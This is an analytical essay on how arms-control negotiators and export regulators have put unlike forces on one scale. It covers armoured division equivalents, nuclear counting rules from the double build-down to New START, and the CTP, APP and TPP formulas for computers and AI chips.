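Joshua Epstein rejected both the 3-to-1 rule and Lanchester's equations. In his model a defender can give up territory to limit its losses, so the result depends partly on how much ground NATO is willing to lose. Lussier ran the model for two sectors, with the Pact attacking 15 days after it began to mobilise. The US V Corps lost no territory, while the northern corps lost a great deal and faced worsening odds. She was reassured that the simulation and the ADE ratios identified the same weak sector. But both calculations assumed the same distribution of forces, so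 their agreement is not independent evidence.

### How much error the scores can bear

The Pact's lead was 75 ADEs to 49, and each total could be wrong by up to 13 ADEs, or 21 per cent of the average score, before the order came into doubt. This limit comes from a method called info-gap analysis, in which Ben-Haim's formula for the error a ranking can tolerate divides the difference between the two scores by their sum (26/124).

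He tested the Army's weights on three versions of Lussier's example division. Her original, the standard force, scores 0.94 ADEs. An "innovative" version with only the newer tanks and helicopters and the better antitank missiles scores about 1.08, and a "conservative" one with only the older or simpler types scores about 0.79. About three quarters of the innovative division's gain comes from its antitank weapons, mainly because it replaces all 300 LAWs and some Dragons with TOW launchers. The rest comes from the better tanks and helicopters. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how experts rate a TOW launcher against a LAW.

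The ranking held despite errors of about 22 per cent in the weights, but it was more sensitive to the assumption that the values of a division's parts can simply be added. Tanks and infantry may be worth more together than apart, and a division may already have more antitank missiles than it can use. Ben-Haim represented all such effects by an unknown function added to each score. If that function could be as large as 7 per cent of the average score, the innovative division might no longer rank above the standard one. The limit was about 9 per cent for the standard and conservative divisions, and 15 per cent for the innovative and conservative ones.

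Ben-Haim's own figures do not support his suggestion that the index might still be usable if experts disagreed by about 25 per cent. He wanted the ranking to hold despite errors several times as large as the disagreement, but it fails at errors of 22 per cent, slightly less than the disagreement itself. For the ranking to hold despite errors three times as large as the disagreement, the experts would have to agree within about 7 per cent.

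### From manpower to equipment

Before they turned to weapons, NATO and the Warsaw Pact tried a simpler unit, the soldier. Their Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks, held from 1973 to 1989, concentrated on the number of troops in central Europe. Counting each soldier as one avoided arguments over how much a tank was worth, but the two alliances could not agree on how many troops the Pact already had there. In 1976 the Pact gave a figure well below NATO's estimate, and the talks ended without settling the difference.

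Equal manpower would not have meant equal numbers of weapons either. American heavy divisions averaged more than 16,000 soldiers and Soviet tank divisions about 10,500, according to Lussier. If each division had about 300 tanks, 160,000 soldiers would fill 10 American divisions with 3,000 tanks, or 15 Soviet ones with 4,500.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set a separate ceiling for each of five classes of equipment. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Because the ceilings were separate, the negotiators did not have to decide how many tanks a helicopter was worth.

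A limit measured in armored division equivalents (ADEs) would have been hard to defend. Under the weights in Lussier's example, a state could have scrapped 300 light anti-tank weapons and added 35 M1 tanks without raising its score. The Warsaw Pact would also have had to accept weights chosen by US Army experts. The latest public weights dated from 1979, and some newer American assessments were classified. A plain count requires few such judgements, and Lippert considers this and speed its main advantages.

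Equal counts also suited NATO. The treaty it proposed, which Lussier analysed in a 1990 paper, deliberately set ceilings a little below NATO's own holdings. The Pact would have had to destroy about 40,000 tanks and NATO about 3,000. By Lussier's scores, the two sides would then have been level on the ground, while NATO would have led by about 1.4 to 1 in the air once reinforcements from outside the region arrived. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had his own reasons to agree. Lippert notes that he was already cutting Soviet forces, partly to help the economy, and wanted to tie those cuts to reductions by NATO.

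### What the treaty left out

The treaty's one-to-one counting ignored differences of purpose as well as quality. The A-10, built to attack tanks, and the F-15, built to shoot down other aircraft, each counted as one combat aircraft. The treaty also left out most naval forces, although the Soviet Union wanted to include them because it thought NATO was stronger at sea. According to Lippert, NATO regarded its navies as essential for protecting the Atlantic supply route, and ships move so easily that limits on them would have been hard to verify.

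The treaty also did not cover heavy bombers or soldiers. A separate 1992 agreement, CFE-1A, limited ground and air personnel but not naval personnel. Neither agreement measured training or supply.

The treaty's five main classes omitted some of the items that matter most to an attacker. Davis and colleagues recommended reducing forward stocks of artillery ammunition, bridging equipment and perhaps mobile air defence units, which an army needs to advance. Most of these would have added little or nothing to a WEI/WUV score, so replacing the equipment counts with ADEs would not have filled the gap. The treaty did place some limits on armoured vehicles that launch bridges, but outside the five classes.

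The treaty no longer binds Russia. An adapted version, signed in 1999, would have replaced the limits on the two alliances with national limits, but it never entered into force. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and completed its withdrawal in November 2023. The United States and its NATO allies in the treaty responded by suspending their own obligations.

### Lippert's proposal for a new agreement

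Lippert designed his scoring system, the Quantitative Approach to Conventional Arms Control (QuACAC), for a future agreement between NATO and Russia. He criticises WEI/WUV for leaving out personnel and support such as command systems. His own formula, shown earlier, includes both.

Unarmed equipment can count too, and a Humvee without a weapon might be worth as much as five ordinary infantry soldiers. A reservist who trains infrequently might count for less than one ordinary soldier, and the parties could include military contractors who do soldiers' work. Lippert suggests scoring warships by displacement and class, or by the number of vertical missile tubes.

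These additions address some of Lussier's complaints about WEI/WUV, but they give the parties more to dispute. If a state's equipment totals one million points, raising its adjustment for maintenance and supply by five percentage points adds 50,000 points. That equals about 476 Russian T-14 tanks at Lippert's lower estimate of 105 points each.

The basic exchange rates are no more settled than they were in 1979. In the Army's index, an M1 tank was worth about 31 rifles, while Lippert's illustrative scores make a T-14 tank worth 105 to 125 soldiers. The comparisons are not exactly alike, but they would lead to very different assessments of an army that relied on infantry. Lippert's formula also keeps the Army's assumption that each additional weapon of a type is worth as much as the last.

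Lippert does not calculate the present balance between NATO and Russia, and his trade of tanks for aircraft is only an illustration, so his method has not yet been tested the way Lussier's three cases tested ADEs. He suggests that an agreement could freeze the balance as it stands when the war in Ukraine ends, or hold one side at its current level while the other moves up or down to a ceiling. The war would supply much of the evidence for the weights. He thinks it has shown that tanks can move less freely than before and that guided rockets are effective against supply lines and command posts, but he calls these lessons tentative because the data are incomplete and unverified.

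## Counting missiles, bombers and warheads

Long-range nuclear forces consist mainly of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. They include fewer kinds of weapon than armies do, but American and Soviet negotiators still had several units to choose from when comparing them. The two countries had built such different forces that the choice of unit often determined which one was ahead.

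### From launchers to counter-military potential

Launchers, which may be silos, submar
ine missile tubes, mobile launchers or bombers, are the easiest unit to count. A count of warheads also reflects how many weapons each launcher carries. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can send towards its targets, including the warheads and the device that releases them. Megatonnage is total explosive yield, measured in millions of tons of TNT.

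Megatonnage overstates the effect of large warheads. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the damaged area grows with the yield to the power of two thirds. For *n* warheads of *y* megatons each, analysts therefore calculate equivalent megatonnage:

EMT = *n* × *y*^(2/3)

This works for cities and other soft targets spread over an area. A hardened missile silo can survive all but a very close explosion, so accuracy matters more. Counter-military potential also divides by the square of the aiming error:

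CMP = *n* × *y*^(2/3)/*c*²

Here *c* is the circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads would land. Halving *c* has the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight.

Suppose one state has a missile with a single 9-megaton warhead and an aiming error of 1 kilometre. Its rival has a missile with ten 0.3-megaton warheads and an aiming error of 250 metres.

| Unit | One warhead of 9 megatons | Ten warheads of 0.3 megatons |
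|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1 | 1 |
| Warheads | 1 | 10 |
| Megatonnage | 9 | 3 |
| Equivalent megatonnage | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Counter-military potential | 4.3 | 71.7 |

The single-warhead missile has three times the megatonnage of the second missile but less than one-sixteenth of its counter-military potential. The two would do about equal damage to cities, but the second would be far more dangerous to silos.

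The real arsenals of the 1980s differed in the same way. The figures for spring 1986 in this table come from Warner, Kent and DeValk (1985), in *Key Issues for the Strategic Offensive Force Reduction Portion of the Nuclear*, a note that the RAND Corporation prepared for the US Air Force:

| Unit | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet total for each American unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1,928 | 2,520 | 1.31 |
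| All warheads and bombs | 11,157 | 9,878 | 0.89 |
| Missile warheads | 7,877 | 9,218 | 1.17 |
| Bomber weapons | 3,280 | 660 | 0.20 |
| Missile throw-weight, million kg | 1.9 | 5.4 | 2.84 |

The Soviet Union had larger land-based missiles, while the United States had more bombers and put more of its missile warheads on submarines. An American who wanted to show a Soviet advantage could cite throw-weight, and a Soviet official could answer with the total number of weapons.

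### Four Soviet measures

Soviet officers had their own way of describing the balance. They called it the correlation of forces, and in its military sense it was a ratio of Soviet strength to enemy strength. Levy (1992), in *Soviet Strategic Nuclear Measures of Effectiveness*, identified four versions for nuclear weapons from open Soviet writings, most of them from the 1960s and 1970s. She cautioned that only the Soviet General Staff knew which formulas it used. Using Western data, she also worked out when the Soviet Union would have drawn level by three of the four:

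| Measure | What each side's total contains | Year of parity |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | Number of warheads | 1984 |
| Equivalent TNT | Yields raised to the power of two thirds | 1972 |
| Anureyev | Equivalent TNT, reduced for losses on the ground and to enemy defences | 1966 or 1984 |
| Destruction potential | Each warhead's power to destroy its assigned target | Not calculated |

The Anureyev measure is named after the Soviet general who proposed it in 1967. He multiplied the equivalent TNT of each type of weapon by the chance that the weapon would survive an enemy attack and the chance that it would get past enemy defences. The two dates come from different assumptions about who strikes first. For a Soviet first strike, Levy assumed that 80 per cent of Soviet forces and 40 per cent of American forces would survive on the ground. She reversed the figures for an American first strike.

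These assumptions can outweigh the inventories. In 1984 the Soviet Union had about 7,300 units of equivalent TNT and the United States about 4,000. Leaving out air defences, the two cases give:

Soviet first strike: (7,300 × 0.8)/(4,000 × 0.4) = 3.65

American first strike: (7,300 × 0.4)/(4,000 × 0.8) = 0.91

The survival rates were only illustrations, but a negotiator would have found it very hard to get a rival to agree to any particular values.

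Destruction potential replaces equivalent TNT with a calculation of damage. In Levy's reconstruction, a warhead with potential *u* against a given target has a 1 − e^(−*u*) chance of destroying it. The value of *u* is about 0.69 × (*R*/*c*)², where *R* is the distance at which the explosion would destroy the target and *c* is the aiming error. Since *R*² is proportional to *y*^(2/3), *u* is proportional to counter-military potential when all the targets are equally hard. The Soviet measure also accounts for the hardness of each target.

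Simple addition overstates what accurate warheads can do, because a silo can be destroyed only once. If *R* equals *c*, the chance of success is 50 per cent. Doubling *R* makes *u* four times as large but raises the chance only to 94 per cent. The American analyst Glenn Kent made a similar point in the 1960s to an Air Force general who wanted to aim two warheads at every Soviet silo and claimed that each had a 0.9 chance of destroying it. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008), Kent recalls replying that the second warhead would then add only 0.09 to the chance of destroying the silo. The general's high figure therefore weakened his case for buying twice as many warheads. At Kent's own estimate of 0.6, the second warhead would add 0.24.

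By the time Levy wrote, American analysts relied most on damage expectancy, which estimates the damage one side's forces would do to a list of targets. It allows for survival, reliability and enemy defences, as the Anureyev measure partly does, but it is not a ratio between the two sides. Soviet writers wanted one framework for nuclear and conventional forces, while Americans had developed separate measures for each. The Soviet military also wanted measures simple enough for commanders to use during a war, whereas Americans focused more on planning and buying forces.

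Even equivalent megatonnage had two versions. Soviet analysts raised every yield to the power of two thirds, but American analysts sometimes used the square root for yields above one megaton. With the square root, the 9-megaton warhead scores 3 instead of 4.3 and no longer nearly equals the ten smaller warheads. The American version gave less weight to the very large warheads that the Soviet Union had favoured.

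Levy concludes that the General Staff probably relied on destruction potential, while continuing to use simple counts. Her best evidence is that the United States had about 900 hardened silos by 1966, and equivalent TNT is a poor measure of the ability to destroy them. She also notes that the average equivalent TNT of a Soviet land-based missile warhead fell from 2.4 to 0.82 between 1974 and 1980, which she thinks unlikely if planners were trying to maximise it. But the total can rise while the average falls. Replacing one 3-megaton warhead with ten 0.3-megaton warheads keeps the total yield the same but raises the equivalent megatonnage from 2.1 to 4.5. In her data, the Soviet lead in equivalent TNT continued to grow until 1984.

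### Glenn Kent's common unit

Kent had looked for a better unit since 1961, when he joined an arms control seminar at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two professors there proposed that each superpower confine its mobile missiles to an area of 2,500 square kilometres. Kent assumed that each attacking missile would destroy everything within 3.5 square kilometres. If both sides had *N* missiles, the number that survived a first strike would be:

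*N* × e^(−3.5*N*/2,500)

This number peaks at 263, when each side has about 714 missiles. Kent assumed that each side would want 300 survivors, so no equal number of missiles could satisfy both. With 3,000 square kilometres, equal forces of about 600 to 1,200 missiles would have been enough. Numerical parity could therefore leave both sides secure or both insecure, depending on the area, which a missile count does not include.

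Kent proposed limiting each side's total destructive power, *n* × *y*^(2/3), instead of its number of missiles. Under a limit of 800 units, a state could build 100 large missiles with eight units each or 800 small ones with one unit each. Kent expected it to choose the small ones, because an enemy would have to spread the same destructive power over eight times as many targets. The points cap in the earlier example encouraged each state to build whatever the formula undervalued. Kent wanted to use the same incentive to move both sides towards forces that were harder to destroy in a first strike.

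Others at the seminar objected that nobody could check the yield of a Soviet warhead. Kent answered that the parties could use the missile's volume instead, since satellites could measure its length and diameter and both countries' rockets were about equally efficient. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s mainly counted launchers, so a Soviet SS-18 counted the same as an American Minuteman, although it had about eight times the throw-weight of a Minuteman III.

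Kent got another chance in 1983, after Senator Sam Nunn proposed a "build-down", under which a state would have to scrap two old missiles or bombers for each new one. Kent objected that a state that built nothing new would not have to cut anything, and that a state could replace two small missiles with one large one. Nunn asked him to write a better version, and Kent and two RAND colleagues, Edward Warner and Randall DeValk, produced the "double build-down".

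Their unit was the standard weapon station. According to Warner and colleagues, a missile with several warheads counted as whichever of these numbers was larger:

- the most warheads its owner had tested on that type of missile
- its throw-weight in kilograms divided by 400

The divisor was 500 for a missile with one warhead. A B-52 bomber counted as 20 stations with cruise missiles and eight without them, and other bombers counted in proportion to their take-off weight. A Soviet Backfire weighed 270,000 pounds and a B-52 weighed 472,000, so a Backfire counted as 4.6 stations. The plan would have limited each side to 8,500 stations and 5,000 missile warheads.

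A comparison of the SS-18 with the American submarine missile Poseidon C-3 shows that the formula falls between a count of warheads and a measure of throw-weight. The last row gives another composite that Warner and colleagues describe.

| Unit | SS-18 | Poseidon C-3 | Worth of one SS-18 in C-3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 10 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Throw-weight, kg | 7,600 | 1,500 | 5.1 |
| Weapon stations | 19 | 14 | 1.4 |
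| Warheads plus throw-weight/500 | 25 | 17 | 1.5 |

The station rule penalized heavy missiles. An SS-18 counted as 19 stations, and a Soviet planner who replaced it with lighter missiles could have 19 warheads for the same score. However, the planner could also add up to nine warheads to the SS-18 itself without raising its score. The separate limit on missile warheads helped to close this loophole.

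The composite also made the two arsenals look more alike. In mid-1983 the Soviet lead in throw-weight was 2.9 to 1. The tables in the RAND memoir, which rate some systems slightly differently, give these totals in weapon stations:

| What the analyst counts | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet stations for each American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles only | 8,990 | 13,700 | 1.52 |
| Missiles and active bombers | 13,656 | 15,986 | 1.17 |
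| The same, with 308 retired American B-52s | 16,674 | 15,986 | 0.96 |

SALT rules still counted those retired bombers, so the choice of what to include could change which side led even under a fixed formula. Warner and colleagues listed the smaller gap as a primary advantage of a composite, because it improved the chances of a compromise. But unlike the cruiser yardstick, the weapon station had a second purpose, which was to discourage both sides from keeping the large missiles that most threatened silos.

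It would also have required real concessions. Warner and colleagues estimated that the United States could keep 275 bombers, 100 of them with cruise missiles. With the full 5,000 missile warheads, that comes to:

5,000 + (100 × 20) + (175 × 8) = 8,400 stations

The Soviet Union would have had to cut its throw-weight from 5.4 million kilograms to about 3.3 million and keep no more than 50 heavy bombers, none of them carrying cruise missiles.

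### Why nobody adopted it

President Ronald Reagan endorsed the double build-down, and his delegation at the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) in Geneva was to present it. The Soviet delegation then walked out to protest the deployment of new American intermediate-range nuclear weapons in Europe. Kent writes that the walkout had nothing to do with the plan's merits, and that by the time agreement became possible in the late 1980s he had turned to other work.

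His explanation covers only the interruption. Talks resumed in 1985, and that December Warner and colleagues, including Kent, reported that many people in Washington considered a composite too complex. The Soviet Union had also proposed a simpler approach in October, under which each side would have no more than 6,000 "nuclear charges", with every warhead or bomb counting as one and no more than 60 per cent on any one kind of launcher. Warner and colleagues thought that a less demanding version of this approach could remove much of the Soviet throw-weight without a new formula.

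The plan also required a trade-off on the American side. Warner and colleagues told the Air Force that it could not expect large Soviet missile cuts if it insisted on enlarging its bomber force. A common unit made this trade-off explicit, and some Americans may have disliked the unit because they objected to giving up bombers for missile cuts.

### What a bomber should count as

Counting bombers was a problem even without a composite measure. In 1986, bombers carried about 29 per cent of American strategic weapons and about 7 per cent of Soviet ones. Any rule that undercounted bomber weapons would therefore have exempted a much larger share of the American arsenal, which is probably why Moscow wanted to count each bomb like a missile warhead.

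The United States had arguments besides self-interest. *New START* (Pifer, 2010) explains that American negotiators regarded bombers as less destabilising than missiles because bombers are slower, can be recalled, and have to get past air defences that no treaty limited. The Soviet Union had 2,500 interceptor aircraft to America's 261, and thousands of surface-to-air missiles where the United States had none.

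The American answer to the Soviet offer of 1985 had the same total of 6,000 weapons, made up of 4,500 missile warheads and 1,500 air-launched cruise missiles, but it didn't count gravity bombs and short-range missiles on bombers. Each side could have had 350 bombers, and Warner and colleagues calculated that the 275 without cruise missiles could carry another 2,200 weapons. By that count, the American limit would have allowed over a third more weapons than the Soviet one.

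Harold Brown, a former US Secretary of Defense, and Lynn Davis suggested counting each bomber weapon as half a missile warhead, as a compromise. A force with 5,000 missile warheads and 3,000 bomber weapons would have scored 6,500.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, signed in 1991, largely followed the American view. It counted a bomber without cruise missiles as one warhead, and a bomber with them as fewer warheads than it could carry. START II, signed in 1993, would have moved towards the Soviet view by counting each nuclear bomber as the number of weapons it was equipped to carry, but it never entered into force. New START, signed in 2010, counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead.

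These rules put very different prices on the same aircraft:

| Proposal or treaty | B-52 with eight bombs | B-52 with 20 cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Double build-down, 1983 | 8 | 20 |
| Soviet proposal, 1985 | 8 | 20 |
| American proposal, 1985 | 0, apart from the limit on bombers | 20 |
| Brown and Davis | 4 | 10 |
| START I | 1 | fewer than 20 |
| New START | 1 | 1 |

A counting rule of this kind is an agreed exchange rate. Under New START, a government could use one unit of its warhead limit for either a single missile warhead or a bomber able to carry 20 weapons.

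### Attributed and actual warheads

START I also used fixed numbers for missiles. Each type counted as carrying a set number of warheads, so an American Trident D-5 counted as eight even if it carried fewer. This made the treaty easier to check, but over time the official totals moved far from the real ones. Pifer gives both for 2009:

| | Attributed under START I | Actually deployed |
|---|---|---|
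| United States | more than 5,900 | about 2,200 |
| Russia | almost 3,900 | 2,600 to 2,700, by most analysts' estimates |

The United States led by about 1.5 to 1 under the treaty's count, but Russia led by about 1.2 to 1 according to estimates of actual deployment. The United States had removed many warheads from its missiles without getting full credit under the counting rule.

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, and let each side choose its own mix of missiles and bombers within those limits. It counted the warheads actually on each missile, which required inspectors to look at individual missiles. Counting actual loads on bombers would have given zero, because neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on board. The treaty instead counted each bomber as one warhead. Pifer calls that figure "somewhat arbitrary",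 but zero would also have been misleading, since crews could load the weapons later.

Ford (2010), in *The “New START” Agreement*, calculated how many weapons the rule could leave out. The United States then had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s, which could carry 20 weapons each, and 16 B-2s, which could carry 16:

(44 × 20) + (16 × 16) = 1,136 weapons

The treaty would count them as 60. Even if each of the 450 land-based and 336 submarine missiles carried a single warhead, the total available could be 1,922, well above the limit of 1,550. Ford's figure is a maximum, not a prediction, and Pifer expected the United States to convert the B-2s and some B-52s to conventional use. Ford was not alarmed, and objected mainly to the claim that the treaty would cut the arsenals by a third.

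His objection also applied to the baseline. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads. The new limit was 30 per cent below the top of that range but only 9 per cent below the bottom.

New START was limited to ten years plus one extension of up to five, and it expired in February 2026. Its limits and counting rules no longer bind either government, so a new agreement would have to decide again how to count bombers. The expiry also ended the legal limit on putting stored warheads back on missiles. Pifer estimated in 2010 that the United States could increase its deployed warheads to perhaps more than 3,000 within months. The estimate is old, but it shows how a country could comply with a cap on deployed warheads and still keep the means to double them.

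## Formulas for computers and AI chips

Since 1991 US officials have used three formulas to score computers and chips and decide which ones companies may export without a licence. An export threshold is easier to set than a treaty cap because the government that writes it does not need its rival's consent. But like nuclear negotiators, these officials had to put unlike machines on one scale. The negotiators could keep one counting rule for ten years or more because missiles and bombers stay in service even longer, whereas manufacturers could redesign computers and chips within months.

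### Composite Theoretical Performance

From August 1991 to April 2006 the measure was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), stated in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Each processor's score was its peak rate multiplied by a factor for word length, the number of binary digits (bits) in the numbers it handles:

score = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + word length/96)

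A 64-bit operation counted as 1 and a 16-bit operation as 0.5. For a machine with several processors, the formula added their scores, usually discounting each one after the first.

The credit for short numbers inflated the scores of cheap processors when their makers added multimedia instructions, which handle several short numbers at once. A processor that could do four 16-bit operations in place of one 64-bit operation doubled its score (4 × 0.5 = 2) but was no better at the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, reported that counting short operations overstated such machines' scientific capability by up to a factor of two. It also said that CTP arguably understated the capability of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and mattered more for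 national security.

GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that government and industry experts already called MTOPS outdated. The measure depended mainly on a processor's clock rate, the number of cycles it completes per second. It ignored how fast a computer retrieves data from memory and how its processors are connected. At a meeting in 1997, specialists found that a machine's actual performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

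Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many computers that each fell below it. By 1999, clusters of off-the-shelf machines had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. These clusters were easier to build than to run, because without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

### Thresholds that followed the market

Officials raised the limit repeatedly. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, give these levels, above which an exporter needed a licence:

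| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 the figures are for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. Military buyers there had a lower limit until August 2000. Over the ten years the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, doubling about once a year. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop scored at least 6,000 MTOPS, 30 times the government's 1992 threshold for a high-performance computer.

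Officials based the limit of 28,000 on sales forecasts. The industry expected a computer with eight processors and a score of 26,000 to be widely available early in 2001, so officials set the limit slightly above that score. The 2002 limit matched the score of a popular server design with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

A law passed in 1997 required the president to justify each increase in the limit by reporting on the foreign availability of such computers, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO found the justification for the increase to 28,000 MTOPS inadequate on all three points. The president's report did not mention that clusters could already exceed the new limit. It covered only 22 of the 172 military applications that a government-sponsored study had found running on computers up to that level. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines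 between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change released. The report did not assess how any particular application would affect American security.

The auditors were right about what the law required, but their evidence on clusters weakened the case for keeping the old limit. If a foreign laboratory could assemble 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, a limit of 20,000 would not have stopped it. Officials were choosing a limit they could enforce, not the level at which computers become dangerous. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a report that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. By 1994 the government had stopped controlling computers at that level, although engineers could still have used the same machine to design a fighter. If a treaty cap rose with the market in this way, it would soon not restrain anyone.

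### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls on arms and civilian goods with military uses, unanimously adopted a new formula proposed by the United States and Japan. It is a rare example of a composite index that many governments have agreed to use. Agreement was easier because members use the index to restrict sales to outsiders without capping their own computers, and because each member decides which licences to grant.

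The formula is called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives it as:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, calculated as operations per clock cycle times the clock rate. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The product of R and W is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. A machine with a peak of 10 teraflops scores 9 WT if it uses vector processors and 3 WT if it does not. Under the first limit of 0.75 WT, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops and any other machine above 2.5 teraflops.

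Officials chose the 0.9 weight for vector machines after analysing how those machines performed on important applications and on Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves large systems of equations. The Bureau of Industry and Security called 0.3, the weight for other machines, "a rough approximation" of how they performed relative to vector machines across a representative range of applications. Both weights are therefore estimates of how much of its theoretical speed a machine delivers on real work.

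Officials also wanted the formula to separate ordinary computers from a class of expensive, specially built ones. The review that led to the formula had picked out this class, which seemed both important for security and possible to control. When officials set the limit at 0.75 WT, they took account of clusters that China had already built. As with the cruiser yardstick, people had some idea of the answer before they settled the weights. But anyone with access to both kinds of computer could test the ratio of 0.9 to 0.3 on real programs, whereas only a battle could have tested Jones's factor of 0.96 for a 6-inch gun.

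APP did not solve the problem of clusters. Examples in the guide allow a comparison of three machines:

| Machine | Processors | Peak, teraflops | APP, WT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 ordinary servers joined by Ethernet | 4,096 Opteron | 21.3 | 0.006 |
| Cray XT3 | 4,096 Opteron | 21.3 | 6.4 |
| Cray X1E | 1,024 vector | 18.4 | 16.6 |

The two Opteron machines have the same number of processors running at the same speed, yet the Cray scores 1,024 times as much. The rules add up processors only if specially designed hardware connects them. For computers on a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, they count only the fastest single server. The Cray's network made it better at some tasks, but not by a factor of a thousand. The gap is that large because officials based the rules on what they thought they could control.

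The formula also leaves out memory. Officials had considered adding the speed of memory and of connections between processors, but the proposed measures were hard to define or required manufacturers' confidential data. By contrast, an exporter can usually calculate APP from a public brochure.

APP remains in use, although some reference works say that plain teraflops replaced it in 2007. As of August 2026, when CustomsMobile last checked its online copy of the regulations, US rules still required licence applications for computers to state an APP. In April of that year the chip maker AMD (2026) published APP values for its server processors and cited the formula in the US control list. The control list that the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department publishes sets the limit at 70 WT, 93 times the 2006 level. AMD's EPYC 9965 processor scores 5.4 WT, so a single chip now has seven times the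 score that required a licence for a whole computer in 2006.

AMD's table also gives the 8-core EPYC 7262 twice the score of the 64-core 7742, presumably because someone misaligned the rows. The formula is simple enough that an official can catch such a mistake with a calculator.

### Total Processing Performance

APP is of little use for AI chips, because a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero. Neural networks tolerate less precise numbers, so AI chips do most of their work at 16 bits or fewer. For these chips the United States uses Total Processing Performance (TPP):

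TPP = 2 × M × L

M is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, and L is the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. Each multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two operations. Chip makers already count both when they quote speeds in teraflops, so TPP is simply teraflops multiplied by bit length. For two NVIDIA chips, the H100 and the H20, which the company designed for China, this gives:

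H100: 990 × 16 = 15,840

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

One H100 therefore counts as 6.7 H20s.

The three official formulas put very different values on short numbers:

| Bit length | Value of one operation under CTP | Under APP | Under TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

None of these columns suits every purpose. An AI developer may work almost entirely in 16-bit arithmetic, which a weapons laboratory that simulates explosions may not need at all. TPP has the practical advantage of staying about the same across bit lengths on many chips, because their speed doubles when the bit length halves. The H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which again gives a TPP of about 15,840.

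### Training a model and running one

The ratio of 6.7 is a fair guide to how the two chips compare in training a model, which consists mostly of arithmetic. It is a worse guide to how they compare in running a finished model, because that also depends on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the H20's bandwidth as 4.0 terabytes per second, which is higher than NVIDIA's figure of 3.35 for the standard H100, even though the H20 is the weaker chip at arithmetic.

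Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each takes up one byte. To produce a token for one user, the H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters and the H100 needs 20.9. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or less than a millisecond on either chip, so memory sets the pace. If a chip serves many users at once, it can read the parameters once for all of them but must do the arithmetic for each. Eventually the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and the H100 pulls ahead:

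| Users served at once | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second | Worth of one H100 in H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 0.8 |
| 22 | 1,060 | 1,050 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1,060 | 2,390 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 1,060 | 7,070 | 6.7 |

These figures are based on peak speeds and leave out the memory each conversation needs. Including that memory would help the H20, because a chip must read that data too. As with Lanchester's machine-gunner, the exchange rate depends on conditions, here varying eightfold with the number of users.

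### Chips designed to the threshold

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to chips that met two conditions. The chip's speed multiplied by bit length had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA's A100 met both, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A chip that failed either condition was not covered by this rule, and NVIDIA soon began selling the A800 in China. Clarke's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* describes the A800 as essentially an A100 with slower connections between chips. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* notes that the controls had never limited the speed of the processors themselves.

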